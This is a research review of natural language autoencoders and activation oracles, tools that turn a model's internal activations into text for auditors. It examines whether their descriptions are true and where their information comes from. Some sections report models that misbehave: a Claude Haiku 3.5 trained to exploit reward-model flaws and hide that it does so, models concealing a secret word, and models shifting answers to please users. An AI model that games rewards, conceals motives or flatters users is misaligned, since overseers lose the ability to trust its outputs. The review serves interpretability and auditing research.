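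Finally, every translator in the table gets credit for stating the topic. An auditor with the transcript would already know whether the conversation was about medicine or law, so B would add nothing, despite its FVE of 0.9.

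## Whether good reconstruction requires true claims

In the invented example, the translator that swapped "adult" and "minor" got a perfect reconstruction score from a jointly trained reader. Real training might rarely produce such a translator. To find out how often false claims accompany good reconstruction, researchers need real descriptions with claims they can check. In practice, the claims they can check are nearly always about the input text.

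### Deleting one claim at a time

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that true claims help reconstruction. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and judge which ones the text supported. They then deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one.

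Both differences were noisy in individual transcripts, and Haiku 4.5 sometimes misjudged claims. The researchers therefore consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

Some of the difference may come from how broad the claims are rather than whether they are true. For this NLA, 64% of claims about a theme were true, compared with 28% of claims about a named entity and 24% of claims about a detail. A text's theme probably affects the activation more than any one detail does. True claims could then affect reconstruction more because a larger share of them are about themes. Comparing true and false claims of equal breadth would test this.

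Related false claims can help reconstruction. One text was about Korean historical records, and the description said that it referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a set of royal annals that the text never mentions. A reconstructor can still infer from this claim that the text is about Korean history, and deleting the claim removes that clue.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a decline in false claims during training, but the rate stayed roughly flat throughout. If true claims help reconstruction more than false ones, further training might be expected to replace the false ones.

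### Replacing a claim with a false alternative

Dingeto applied a stricter test to the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model changed one claim in a description to a false alternative, such as a different name, and left everything else as it was. He scored the reconstruction before and after the change with

r = (cos(ĥ, h) − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

Here ĥ is the reconstructed activation, h is the original, and c₀ is the average cosine similarity between reconstructions and mismatched activations. The score r is 0 for chance-level reconstruction and 1 for perfect reconstruction. A claim is grounded if changing it lowers r by more than a chosen threshold.

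The descriptions scored 0.84, but only 4.2% of their 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10. For the great majority of claims, a wrong name or number would have earned the verbalizer almost the same reward.

The real share is probably higher, because the test often misses claims that matter. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, the reconstruction score recovered that topic only 28% of the time. A description may also convey the same fact in several places, so that changing it in one place has little effect.

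Careless editing causes the opposite error. When Dingeto tried one language model as the editor, only 68% of its edits changed the intended claim and nothing else. Most of the others also rewrote the surrounding text, which made grounding look about seven times as common. The published figures come from a different editor, whose edits were valid 99% of the time.

Dingeto attributes the low share mainly to information missing from the activations. Linear probes recovered the general subject of a text from the activation about three times as accurately as they recovered specific facts. If an activation doesn't contain a person's name, no name will improve the reconstruction, so training doesn't favor the correct one. The words still matter collectively, since masking all the content words in a description reduced the score from 0.84 to 0.04, while paraphrasing reduced it only to 0.75.

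This also helps reconcile the two tests. Deleting a claim about a Korean king removes a clue that the text is about Korea, but replacing him with another Korean king keeps that clue. Deletion therefore measures whether a claim helps reconstruction at all, while replacement measures whether its specific content helps.

Rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims barely changed the share of its claims that were grounded. Dingeto tried two training methods that both increased the reward, but at the middle threshold the share went from 2.1% to 2.5% with one and to 2.0% with the other. The verbalizer had instead learned to merge and repackage its sentences, which changed what the reward counted as a unit.

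### Private codes in synthetic stories

With Qwen, the reconstruction mostly did not depend on specific claims. Dingeto also found cases where it depended on false claims. He trained small target models on stories made by filling in a template, so he knew every fact in them. In one of his two templates, a character's name, a place and an object come before the point where he reads the activation. An activity and an ending come after it, and the template picks them at random, so the activation cannot contain them.

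He then trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor on these activations, following the structure of the usual procedure. The table shows the result for one story and the result for a target model trained with a remedy described below. The drops are how much r fell when he changed the stated word.

| Fact | True value | Stated, ordinary target model | Drop | Stated, target model with remedy | Drop |
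|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 | Mia | 0.33 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 | forest | 0.32 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 | compass | 0.33 |
| Later activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 | juggle | 0.00 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 | acorn | 0.00 |

The description from the ordinary model scored 0.94, although only the name was right, and changing the name made almost no difference. The word "paint" mattered most, but it describes an event the target model had not yet reached. It must have stood for something else that the activation did contain, under a private code shared only by this verbalizer and reconstructor, like the swapped words in the numerical example.

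Private codes appeared in all five runs with ordinary target models. The share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true ones.

To check that the convention was private, Dingeto trained another reconstructor that had never received this verbalizer's output. With this reconstructor, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23% for the facts that carried codes. The true claims stayed grounded, whereas a reconstructor that was worse overall would have lost them too.

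This shows that ordinary reconstruction training can produce private codes, but not that they are common in large NLAs. Each fact in the stories had at most 20 possible values and every description followed a template, so using "market" to mean "forest" did not make the descriptions less fluent. The paraphrase tests on Claude's NLAs found little evidence of hidden messages, but a paraphrase would keep "market" and so preserve this kind of code. Dingeto, however, found a similar pattern with Pythia-160M, a very small language model trained on real text. At the lowest threshold, 48% of the words its verbalizer stated were grounded, and only 6% were true.

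### Making the target model easier to read

Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, changes the target model instead of the NLA. While the target model trains, small linear classifiers try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their error is added to the usual training loss:

L = L_text + w · L_facts

L_text is the model's error in predicting text, L_facts is the classifiers' error, and w is the weight given to L_facts. The target model therefore learns to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read.

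In the synthetic stories, this worked almost perfectly. New probes recovered all the chosen facts, new verbalizers stated them correctly nearly every time, and none of the five runs produced private codes. The error in predicting text rose by only 0.001 nats. As the table shows, the verbalizer still invented an ending, but the reconstruction no longer depended on any false claim.

The improvement on Pythia-160M was partial. With 64 chosen words, 44% of the words in the verbalizer's output were true, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. A probe that identified the same number of the words present was right about 80% of the time, so the verbalizer's output still left out much of what the activation contained. With 64 words, prediction error increased by 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero, but with 512 the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats.

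The method has other drawbacks. When Dingeto continued training the model without the classifiers, most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps. A developer would therefore have to keep using the classifiers in all later training, though using them at every tenth step preserved most of the benefit. Someone also has to choose the facts in advance, which gives up the main attraction of NLAs, that they can report things nobody thought to look for. And the model may not use a fact even if it is readable. Altering the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behavior.

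### Training from deliberately false descriptions

An NLA's warm start normally uses another model's sincere guesses about what the target model is computing. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner asked Claude for false guesses instead. Claude had to identify the features that the target model would need and then write related nonsense. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

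Zhang and Turner trained one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B from these summaries and another from normal ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in both NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for partly correct claims.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE of the reconstructor on Claude's summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reconstruction training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
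| Claims true of the text, after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text, after reconstruction training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Reconstruction training nearly closed the gap in FVE without making the false descriptions true. It also made the normal descriptions less true than they were at the start.

The same training is good at removing content that doesn't help the reconstructor. Besides the fixed sentence about Carthage, Zhang and Turner tried summaries that expressed a love of Carthage in every point, which is harder to separate from the rest. After 200 iterations, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned Carthage. If false claims hurt reconstruction as much as irrelevant content does, they should have disappeared about as quickly.

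Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for the high FVE. One is that the descriptions contained a little true information, which was enough to produce it. Even when Claude was told to write nonsense, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and so did the resulting verbalizer in the example they give. The last paragraph of a description, which is about that word, contributes far more to the reconstruction than the others. An NLA trained only on the last paragraphs of normal summaries reached an FVE of 0.67.

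The other explanation is that the false claims varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn. For a test passage about exercise equipment, the verbalizer trained on false summaries wrote that the text described a book on exercise. That is wrong, but the verbalizer would be unlikely to write it about a recipe.

The first explanation limits what the experiment shows. A claim that quotes the last word correctly but misdescribes its role may get almost no credit from the judge, yet it still gives the reconstructor true information. So the experiment shows that an NLA can score well when nearly all its claims are false, but not that it can do so without any true information. The experiment also used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of training documents.

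### Whether confabulation grows as reconstruction improves

To measure how closely the growth of unsupported claims and writing defects followed FVE, Lek and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compare each description with its source text and count the assertions that the text contradicted or did not support. The researchers combined this share, R, with the number of writing defects per description, D, in an index that starts at 1 after the warm start:

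I(t) = ½ [R(t)/R(0) + D(t)/D(0)]

Over training, the correlation between this index and FVE was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. Half of the index measures bad writing, which grew faster than unsupported claims did. Late in training, the share of unsupported claims had risen by up to 11 percentage points, while descriptions had gained an average of 0.7 to 1 writing defects each, and finished with about 1.5. And any two quantities that both rise during a training run will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

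Lek and colleagues applied the same judge to four NLAs that Anthropic had released. They also tested how useful the descriptions were to a reader without the source text. In one test, the reader answered questions about the text's topic, sentiment, grammar and similar properties. In the other, it had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

| Released NLA | Properties of the text | True continuation | Unsupported assertions |
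|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A reader can evidently use a description to choose the right continuation nearly every time, even when most of its claims are false. It is probably enough for the description to get the subject and the last few words right.

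Translators trained with the denoising reward that Lek and colleagues designed confabulated less than those trained the ordinary way. The share of unsupported assertions fell from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen, 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma and 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus, with similar usefulness. This suggests that some of the confabulation comes from the particular reward and isn't necessary for an informative description. The researchers caution that the training setups also differed in other ways, so they can't attribute the whole effect to the reward. Most assertions were still unsupported, and the researchers acknowledge that the new reward can favor unsupported wording too.

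The studies disagree about the trend. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a flat rate of false claims in Claude's NLAs, Lek and colleagues found a rising rate, and Zhang and Turner found a steep fall in true claims. One obvious difference is that Claude models are much larger than the 7- to 12-billion-parameter target models in the other two studies. Claude's NLAs can also write longer descriptions.

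Different definitions may also explain some of the difference in results. The flat rate counts claims that are verifiably false, whereas Lek and colleagues also count those that the text neither supports nor contradicts. If training replaces vague claims with specific guesses, many of which the text doesn't settle, the share of unsupported claims would rise even if the share of contradicted ones stayed the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judge in Zhang and Turner's study skipped claims it couldn't settle. However, that judge gave nonsensical claims a score of 0, so its results partly reflect worsening prose.

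The three studies also used three different judges. A uniformly stricter judge would change the measured level of confabulation but would not turn a flat trend into a rising one. A judge that was especially strict about garbled sentences or specific details could, because these become more common during training. Running all three judges on the same descriptions would show how much of the disagreement comes from the judges. For now, the evidence that reconstruction training increases confabulation is fairly good for small open models and absent for Claude. None of the three studies found that this training makes a normally trained NLA more truthful.

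### Identifying a state without describing it

These results fit Šekrst and Geld's argument that a description only has to identify an activation for the activation to be rebuilt. They compare this to Saul Kripke's point that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving the term's meaning. The length of a certain stick in Paris once fixed what "one metre" referred to, but someone who knows only that has not learned what a metre is. Similarly, an NLA's description can identify an internal state without explaining what the state does.

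Šekrst and Geld also reinterpret the deletion experiment. They argue that if reconstruction measured truth, all false claims should count equally against a description, whether or not they are related to the text. But related false claims helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. This would happen if a claim helps by moving the reconstructor's prediction closer to the activation. True claims would then help most only because they usually move the prediction closest.

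This reading fits the data, but so does another. The false claim about the Korean annals implies several true ones, such as that the text is about Korea and about historical records, so a measure of partial truth would also rank it above an unrelated falsehood. Closeness and partial truth are hard to separate for claims about what a text or an activation contains.

The difference between reconstructing well and making true claims is clearer for claims about purpose, which the deletion experiment did not test. "The model mentions the deadline to be helpful" and "the model mentions the deadline to put pressure on the user" share most of their words but have opposite implications for an auditor. A reconstructor would treat them differently only if "to be helpful" and "to put pressure on the user" changed its prediction in different ways.

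In the steering experiments, changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description changed the rebuilt vector enough to alter the model's choice of numbers, so the words describing the state's role clearly had an effect. Šekrst and Geld accept this but do not think it answers the objection, because it does not support the reconstruction score. In their view, the new word selects a different region of activation space, and the reconstructor produces a vector in that region. The evidence about what that region does came from steering the model and observing its answers. A word that led to the same region but misdescribed its role would have had the same reconstruction score.

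I think this reply succeeds against the score as a test of any single description.

This account is less convincing for NLAs in general. The reconstructor starts as a copy of a language model, so at first it responds to words according to their ordinary meanings, and a misleading word will often lead it to the wrong region of activation space. Tests with an independent reconstructor can help show how much training weakens this reliance on ordinary meanings.

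Denamganaï offers a related conjecture about why descriptions are so poor at separating true accounts from false ones. Descriptions of two different activations differ in many places, so a reconstructor can easily distinguish them. A true and a false account of the same activation may differ in only one claim, and a reconstructor that responds smoothly to small changes in wording will produce nearly the same vector for both. Training would then reward whatever distinguishes activations from one another, with little reward for getting each claim right. Dingeto's finding that few claims are grounded fits this conjecture well. Denamganaï doubts the strongest version, that the best-scoring NLAs would almost never separate true accounts from false ones, because truth and good reconstruction could go together in some data.

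### Rewarding true claims directly

If reconstruction doesn't reward truth enough, researchers can add a reward for true claims. Choosing among an existing verbalizer's outputs helps little. When Dingeto had a judge pick the most truthful of five descriptions, the share of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%.

The 50 extra rounds of factuality training by Bazzani and Mossing changed the verbalizer itself. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received the text up to the relevant token, four sampled continuations of it, and a group of descriptions. It gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy, and the verbalizer's reward became

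reward = reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

The researchers set β so that the judge's score accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. Specific, correct claims raised the score, and misquotations and invented details lowered it sharply. Vague claims added almost nothing to it.

Accuracy improved without meaningfully worse results on the researchers' other tests, except for the reduced sensitivity to injected concepts. A separate vagueness rating rose only slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

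An earlier attempt penalized false claims throughout training, but apparently reduced them only by making the descriptions vaguer. For example, one source text announced an event run by a Korean language program. The ordinary NLA placed the event at Loyola Chicago and mentioned Berkeley, neither of which appears in the passage shown. The NLA with the longer supervision described an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation" and said the setting was "likely" a university.

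The verbalizer probably becomes vague because it can avoid a penalty for a false detail either by finding the right detail or by leaving it out. If the activation doesn't contain the name of the university, the verbalizer can only leave the name out. Even when the activation does contain the detail, hedging may be easier to learn than reading it correctly. A short period of supervision at the end, after reconstruction training has taught the verbalizer to be specific, gives it less time to drift toward vague language.

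*Faithful Activation Verbalization* uses a verbalizer that tries to write out the source text rather than interpret the activation. A separate model, which receives no further training, then answers questions about that text. Across six kinds of text, this method recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best earlier method and details up to 9.3 points more often. It also invented fewer details in a case study on unfamiliar material. An auditor can inspect the intermediate text, but that text is a reconstruction of the input and contains no claims about what the target model was doing with it.

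The judge in Bazzani and Mossing's training has a similar limit. Its instructions are to neither reward nor penalize claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state. The verbalizer therefore gets no direct feedback on the claims that auditors most want to rely on, and any improvement in them would have to carry over from learning to describe the text accurately.

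## Whether the description reports the target model, its input or the translator

An auditor may learn nothing new about the target model from a verbalizer's accurate description of the input. Suppose the target model processes a fragment of text about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the verbalizer, when asked for the official currency, outputs "the New Zealand dollar". The target model may have retrieved this fact while processing the fragment, in which case its activations encode the dollar. Or the activations may encode only the words of the fragment, and the verbalizer could then recover "New Zealand" from them and supply the currency from its own training.

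The answer contains privileged information only in the first case. Privileged information is available from the target model's internals but not from its input text alone. The answer is correct either way, so scoring it can't show where it came from. Most verbalizers also start as copies of their target models, so facts about currencies stored in the target model are usually stored in the verbalizer too.

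The information in a description can also come from the question. The coin fragment comes from a test by Li and colleagues, who studied whether verbalizers convey privileged information at all. When they added to the question that the currency must be the shekel, a verbalizer trained on the LatentQA data replied that it was "indeed the Shekel".

### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues first checked whether a common benchmark requires activations. Its six tasks ask for a fact about something mentioned in a short text, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. They compared a trained verbalizer given the target model's activations with an ordinary copy of the same model given the text.

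With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and verbalizer, both approaches averaged 0.64. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model did better, at 0.68 against 0.61. Patchscopes, the untrained method, scored 0.38 with Llama and 0.27 with Ministral.

The trained verbalizer may still have used what the target model had computed, since two systems can get the same score by different methods. But a high score on these tasks is no evidence of privileged information, and researchers had used these tasks to argue that verbalizers reveal a model's computation.

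Unlike the text-only model, which was given the exact text, a verbalizer would have to recover it from the activations. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Llama 3 to write out the input from the activations at layer 15. Given the activations from every token, the copy reproduced the input almost perfectly, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. A chat model that received only the reconstructed text then averaged 0.64 on the six tasks, the same as the verbalizer.

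A single activation was much harder to invert. The best reconstructions scored 13 on BLEU and usually kept a sentence's structure but got its details wrong. For example, a fragment about a team moving to Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one about a move to the Emirates Stadium in the same year. Answers based on these reconstructions averaged 0.31, somewhat below Patchscopes. Text inversion therefore explains verbalizers that receive every token's activation more completely than it explains those that receive only one.

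### People whom only the target model knows

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues taught the target model facts that the verbalizer had never encountered. They made up 72 people, each with a country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target model on hundreds of biographies and interviews about each person. They then ran the target model on "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the verbalizer about that person.

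They made three versions of the facts. In the first, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, both the names and the attributes are invented, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays Zephyrball. The table gives Llama 3's average accuracy over the six attributes.

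| Facts taught to the target model | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled attributes | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Invented names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second row makes it unlikely that the verbalizer was reading the target model's new knowledge in the first row, because accuracy collapsed once the name no longer hinted at the answer. Patchscopes still scored 12%, but it gets credit if any of its 32 outputs contains the answer. When Li and colleagues gave a text-only model 32 attempts, it averaged 8%.

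They also scored the verbalizer's answers about the shuffled people against the original, stereotypical facts. The verbalizer named the stereotypical country 94% of the time and the country the target model had learned 3% of the time. So when the target model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, the verbalizer would typically still report that he was Pakistani.

Li and colleagues conclude that the verbalizer relied on its own knowledge, which is the most natural reading. But the target model had the same associations between names and countries before its fine-tuning, and its activations may still have encoded them. "Pakistan" would then correctly report something in the activation, though not what the model had learned about this person.

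### Whether the facts were in the activations

The zeros in the last row could mean that the invented facts were missing from the activations, even though the target model had learned them. The model completed sentences about these people correctly between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the attribute, but knowledge stored in a model's weights need not appear in every activation. To process "My name is Gravos Brixuna", the model doesn't need to retrieve his favorite board game. If it doesn't retrieve it, no verbalizer could find the game in those activations.

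The scoring was also strict, because the verbalizer got credit only if it wrote a made-up word, such as "Zephyrball", that it had never come across. A verbalizer that extracted only that Brixuna plays some unusual ball game would have scored zero. Asking it to choose from a list would have been a more sensitive test, as it was for the secret words in the calibration study by Torrielli and colleagues.

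A probe could show whether the facts were readable. Li and colleagues trained one in a follow-up experiment with 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. On 40 people held out from training, the probe was right only 25% of the time on average. A random guess would be right at least 10% of the time, so there was only a little signal.

This result is hard to interpret because the probe was weak. It was trained on 160 people, each represented by a vector of 4,096 numbers, and it received only the last token's activation, while the trained verbalizer received the activations at every token. A better probe might have recovered more. For one attribute, the person's country, the target model's own recall was only 20%, so there was little to find. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the verbalizer missed readable facts in the activations.

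In the same follow-up, Li and colleagues taught the verbalizer facts about the first 160 people before training it to read activations. It now averaged 24% on the held-out people. They suggest that verbalizers may need training on the same kind of data as their targets, which would severely limit their use, since an auditor often doesn't know what a model has learned.

In the reverse test, the verbalizer had been trained on facts about the invented people and the target model had not. A faithful verbalizer should score no better than chance here, because a model cannot encode facts it has never learned. The trained verbalizer averaged 27%. Some of this may be guessing from a short list of answers it had learned, but its accuracy was slightly lower when the target model had learned the facts. This lack of improvement is what we would expect if the answers came mostly from the verbalizer.

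This result doesn't depend on the probe, because the facts about Gravos Brixuna were certainly not in the activations of a model that hadn't learned them, whether or not they were readable from the activations of a model that had. An auditor who trusted this verbalizer would have attributed to the target model facts that came from the verbalizer.

Li and colleagues found one small sign of information passing between models with different knowledge. They described a person by the shuffled attributes and ended the prompt with "Their name is", so that the target model was about to produce the name. A verbalizer that linked the same names to other attributes got part of the name right in up to 14% of cases, but only from the last few layers, and it never got a full name. A model's late activations must largely specify the word it is about to write, so that word is probably the easiest kind of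 content to read.

A translator from another model family might help keep the two sources of knowledge apart, but when Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama 3's activations, it averaged only about 8% on the six original tasks. They attribute this partly to possible shortcomings in their training.

### Oracles that find what the text omits

In the study that introduced activation oracles, Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on invented people and got a different result. They rebuilt the dataset with 100 people and shuffled attributes, then taught the facts to several target models. The oracles were trained only on the original versions of those models, so they could not have learned the facts in training, and the input again contained only a name.

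For the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%. It is fairer to compare these scores with the 4% that Li and colleagues found for shuffled facts than with the zeros for invented words, because the answers here were ordinary words such as "pizza". The open models' gain over 5% is modest, but neither the name nor the oracle's own knowledge explains it. For Haiku, the amount of oracle training made no clear difference, and Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why its scores were so much higher.

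They also question whether higher scores were possible. Their target models answered open-ended questions about these people with over 80% accuracy, but were near chance when the same questions required a yes or no. Knowledge that a model can't use when a question is rephrased may not be encoded robustly enough for an oracle to read. They cite the 25% that Li and colleagues' probe achieved, but note that their own dataset had too few examples of each attribute to train a probe.

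The secret-word models, which hint at a word they never say, provide better evidence. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports much higher rates than the original study's 21% for its own secret-word models, built on Qwen3-8B. An oracle trained only on the ordinary version of Qwen named the word 93% of the time when such a model was giving a hint.

A hint is evidence about the word, so that figure could partly reflect text inversion. The researchers therefore also had the models write controlled text that revealed little about the word. Recovery remained strong for the models trained to cooperate with the user but was weaker for those trained to refuse all questions about the secret. An oracle that only recovered nearby text and answered from general knowledge should have failed on this text.

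These successes contradict the idea that a verbalizer must share the target model's special knowledge, but the failures on biographical facts are still unsurprising. A secret word influences nearly everything its model does, and simple probes could tell the models apart with near-perfect accuracy even on unrelated prompts. But a favorite drink is one of hundreds of facts about invented people, and it affects what the model does only when someone asks about it.

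More familiarity with the target model can even make an oracle worse. The researchers trained further oracles directly on activations from the secret-word models. For the cooperative models with the strongest training, they compared how often each kind of oracle named the word:

| Activations the oracle was trained on | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The ordinary model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
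| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

One plausible explanation is that the word left a trace in every activation in the last oracle's training data but never helped answer a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Training a translator can therefore remove information from its descriptions as well as add it. An auditor who trains an oracle on a suspect model to make it better at reading that model might get one that misses the information hidden in it.

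### The audit of a hidden motive

The most ambitious test of this kind is an audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. They first trained it on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these supposed flaws and to conceal that it was doing so.

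An auditing agent, built on another Claude model, had to discover why the target model behaved oddly. Its report had to establish that the target knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models, not only that it added chocolate to recipes. Agents could succeed with only an NLA and the ability to talk to the target. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. Some descriptions named the Oxford study. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not their common cause.

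The agents had no access to the target's training data, and the NLA's training texts included none of the synthetic documents. But the researchers had initialized the NLA from the audited model, so its weights already contained information about the fictional study. The verbalizer could have detected chocolate in a recipe and described the study from its own weights, just as Li and colleagues' verbalizer produced facts about people on whom its target had no information.

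A difference between layers suggests that the activations did contribute. NLAs trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific quirks but not reward models, while the NLA trained just before the midpoint mentioned both. They all began with the same knowledge, so memory alone would not explain the difference. Lindsey and colleagues, using a different method, had also found features for reward-model bias near the midpoint but not later. Still, separate training runs can differ for other reasons, and the researchers don't understand why the number of mentions jumped halfway through training for the NLA that mentioned both.

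A more direct check would be to give this verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 writing the same recipe. If its descriptions often mentioned the Oxford study, those mentions would have to come from the translator.

How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. The verbalizer began as a copy of the suspect model, so the suspect model probably also learned any fact that the verbalizer recalls from its initial weights. Either source is enough to discover that the suspect model had absorbed a document about reward models. But to show that it was acting on this knowledge when it added the chocolate, the auditor needs evidence that the information was active in the suspect model at that moment, which a memory in the verbalizer's weights would not provide.

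### When descriptions are more useful than the text

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but can't report when asked. They collected blog posts by authors in three age groups, prose from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by writers with nine different first languages. They removed any document that gave away the age group, period or first language. These attributes help a model predict a writer's next word, but chat training gives it little practice in stating them.

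Qwen3-8B then predicted the attribute, either from the document or from NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random positions in the document. It was more accurate with the descriptions than with the document for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question that the researchers tried.

The same model made both guesses, so the descriptions must have contained something it couldn't readily extract from the text. They made information about the text easier to use, though they can't have added any. This is the best evidence so far that NLA descriptions can be more useful than the input to a reader as capable as the target model.

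The advantage disappeared for a stronger reader. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with the descriptions. The text already contained the evidence about each writer, so an auditor with access to a stronger model could have asked that model instead. Similarly, in the CHIVE tests, transcript readers much stronger than the target model gained nothing from an NLA.

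It is also uncertain whether Qwen had identified the writers' first languages before the verbalizer did. The verbalizer's warm start used summaries written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, and the verbalizer may have learned from them to detect and mention signs of a writer's background. It also produced eight descriptions at each position, so Qwen was given 32 to 64 descriptions, in effect many separate attempts to characterize the text.

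A suitable comparison would be a copy of Qwen with the same training and number of attempts, but with text as its input instead of activations. The gain would come from the training if this copy's descriptions were equally helpful, and at least partly from the activations if they were less helpful. Bauer and colleagues tried something similar with activation oracles. They trained a model on the same objective but gave it all the text up to the relevant point instead of activations, and it performed similarly to an oracle. They ran this comparison only once, early in their project, and don't consider it strong evidence.

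They also point out that such a model could compute the same activations internally, because it began as a copy of the target. Equal performance would therefore show that an auditor who has the text can get the information without the oracle, but not that the activations lack it. The oracle could still help establish which activations contain the information.

### Tasks that nearby text cannot solve

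*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* applies these concerns to the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for Qwen3 models. An oracle trained mostly on context prediction should be good at recovering nearby text, so the paper uses three tasks designed to make that skill useless. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

In the first test, the target model had to answer an arithmetic problem immediately, and the oracle had to predict the answer before the model wrote it. The oracle gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem. The researchers didn't check whether the correct number ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, so the oracle may have had some information that its answers didn't show.

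The second task used logic and mathematics problems, some of which lacked necessary information. The target model wrote some short, neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", both when the information was there and when it was missing. The model's state should have differed between the two versions, even though the words were identical. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing.

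In the third task, the model changed its answer to suit the user and then justified it without mentioning the user. The oracle couldn't reliably distinguish these replies from honest ones, partly because of the badly placed yes/no cutoff that Bauer and colleagues identified.

The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of their explanations were correct and specific, but a language model could produce roughly half of these from the preceding text alone. That left about 5% that it could not produce. The researchers then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would change course for a different reason, while keeping the words at the point of measurement the same. In one case, the edit made the model check a multiplication by its last digit instead of with an algebraic identity. The oracle's explanation changed to match, but the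 phrase "units digit" appeared just before the point it was reading. In every case where the oracle updated correctly, its answer repeated a nearby keyword like this.

Bauer and colleagues found that the amount of input makes a large difference on such questions. The original oracle's explanations averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it was given only the last activation and 2.10 when it was given activations from the last 50 tokens, slightly better than Qwen3-8B with the full text. The oracle therefore seems to add something beyond the text, at least for a reader of Qwen's ability. But longer runs of activations also make text inversion easier. Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles trained for tasks like these matched simple probes but never clearly beat them.

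The translator's own knowledge confounded a case study on censorship. Some Chinese models know about politically sensitive events but refuse to discuss them or give false accounts. An oracle built from such a model has the same knowledge, and its training seems to make it less reluctant to share what it knows. When researchers asked oracles what a model was hiding about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, they sometimes got more censored information with no activations inserted than with real ones. The oracle's answers were true of the world, and probably of what the target model knew, but they did not come from the activations.

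The same oracles did show sensitivity in other settings. When the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly toward the idea of pirates, the oracle detected the push before the text visibly changed. Given four options, it also chose the right reason for a change of course more often than a text-only model did, although that test had only 15 questions. As with secret words, the oracles did best when the content was strong and persistent or when there were few possible answers.

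### Controls that separate the sources

The paper on the released oracles recommends two standard checks for future work: tasks that can't be solved from nearby text, and a run with no activations. The other experiments bring the number of useful controls to four. Each rules out one explanation for a correct answer but leaves others open.

| Control | What a continued success rules out | What could still explain it |
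|---|---|---|
| Compare with no activation, or with one from an unrelated text | The wording of the question or the translator's habits | The input text, with or without the translator's knowledge |
| Compare with an equally capable reader of the text | Information that this reader can get from the input | Better training or more attempts for the translator |
| Teach facts to the target model only | The translator's own knowledge of those facts | Names or other clues from which it can guess |
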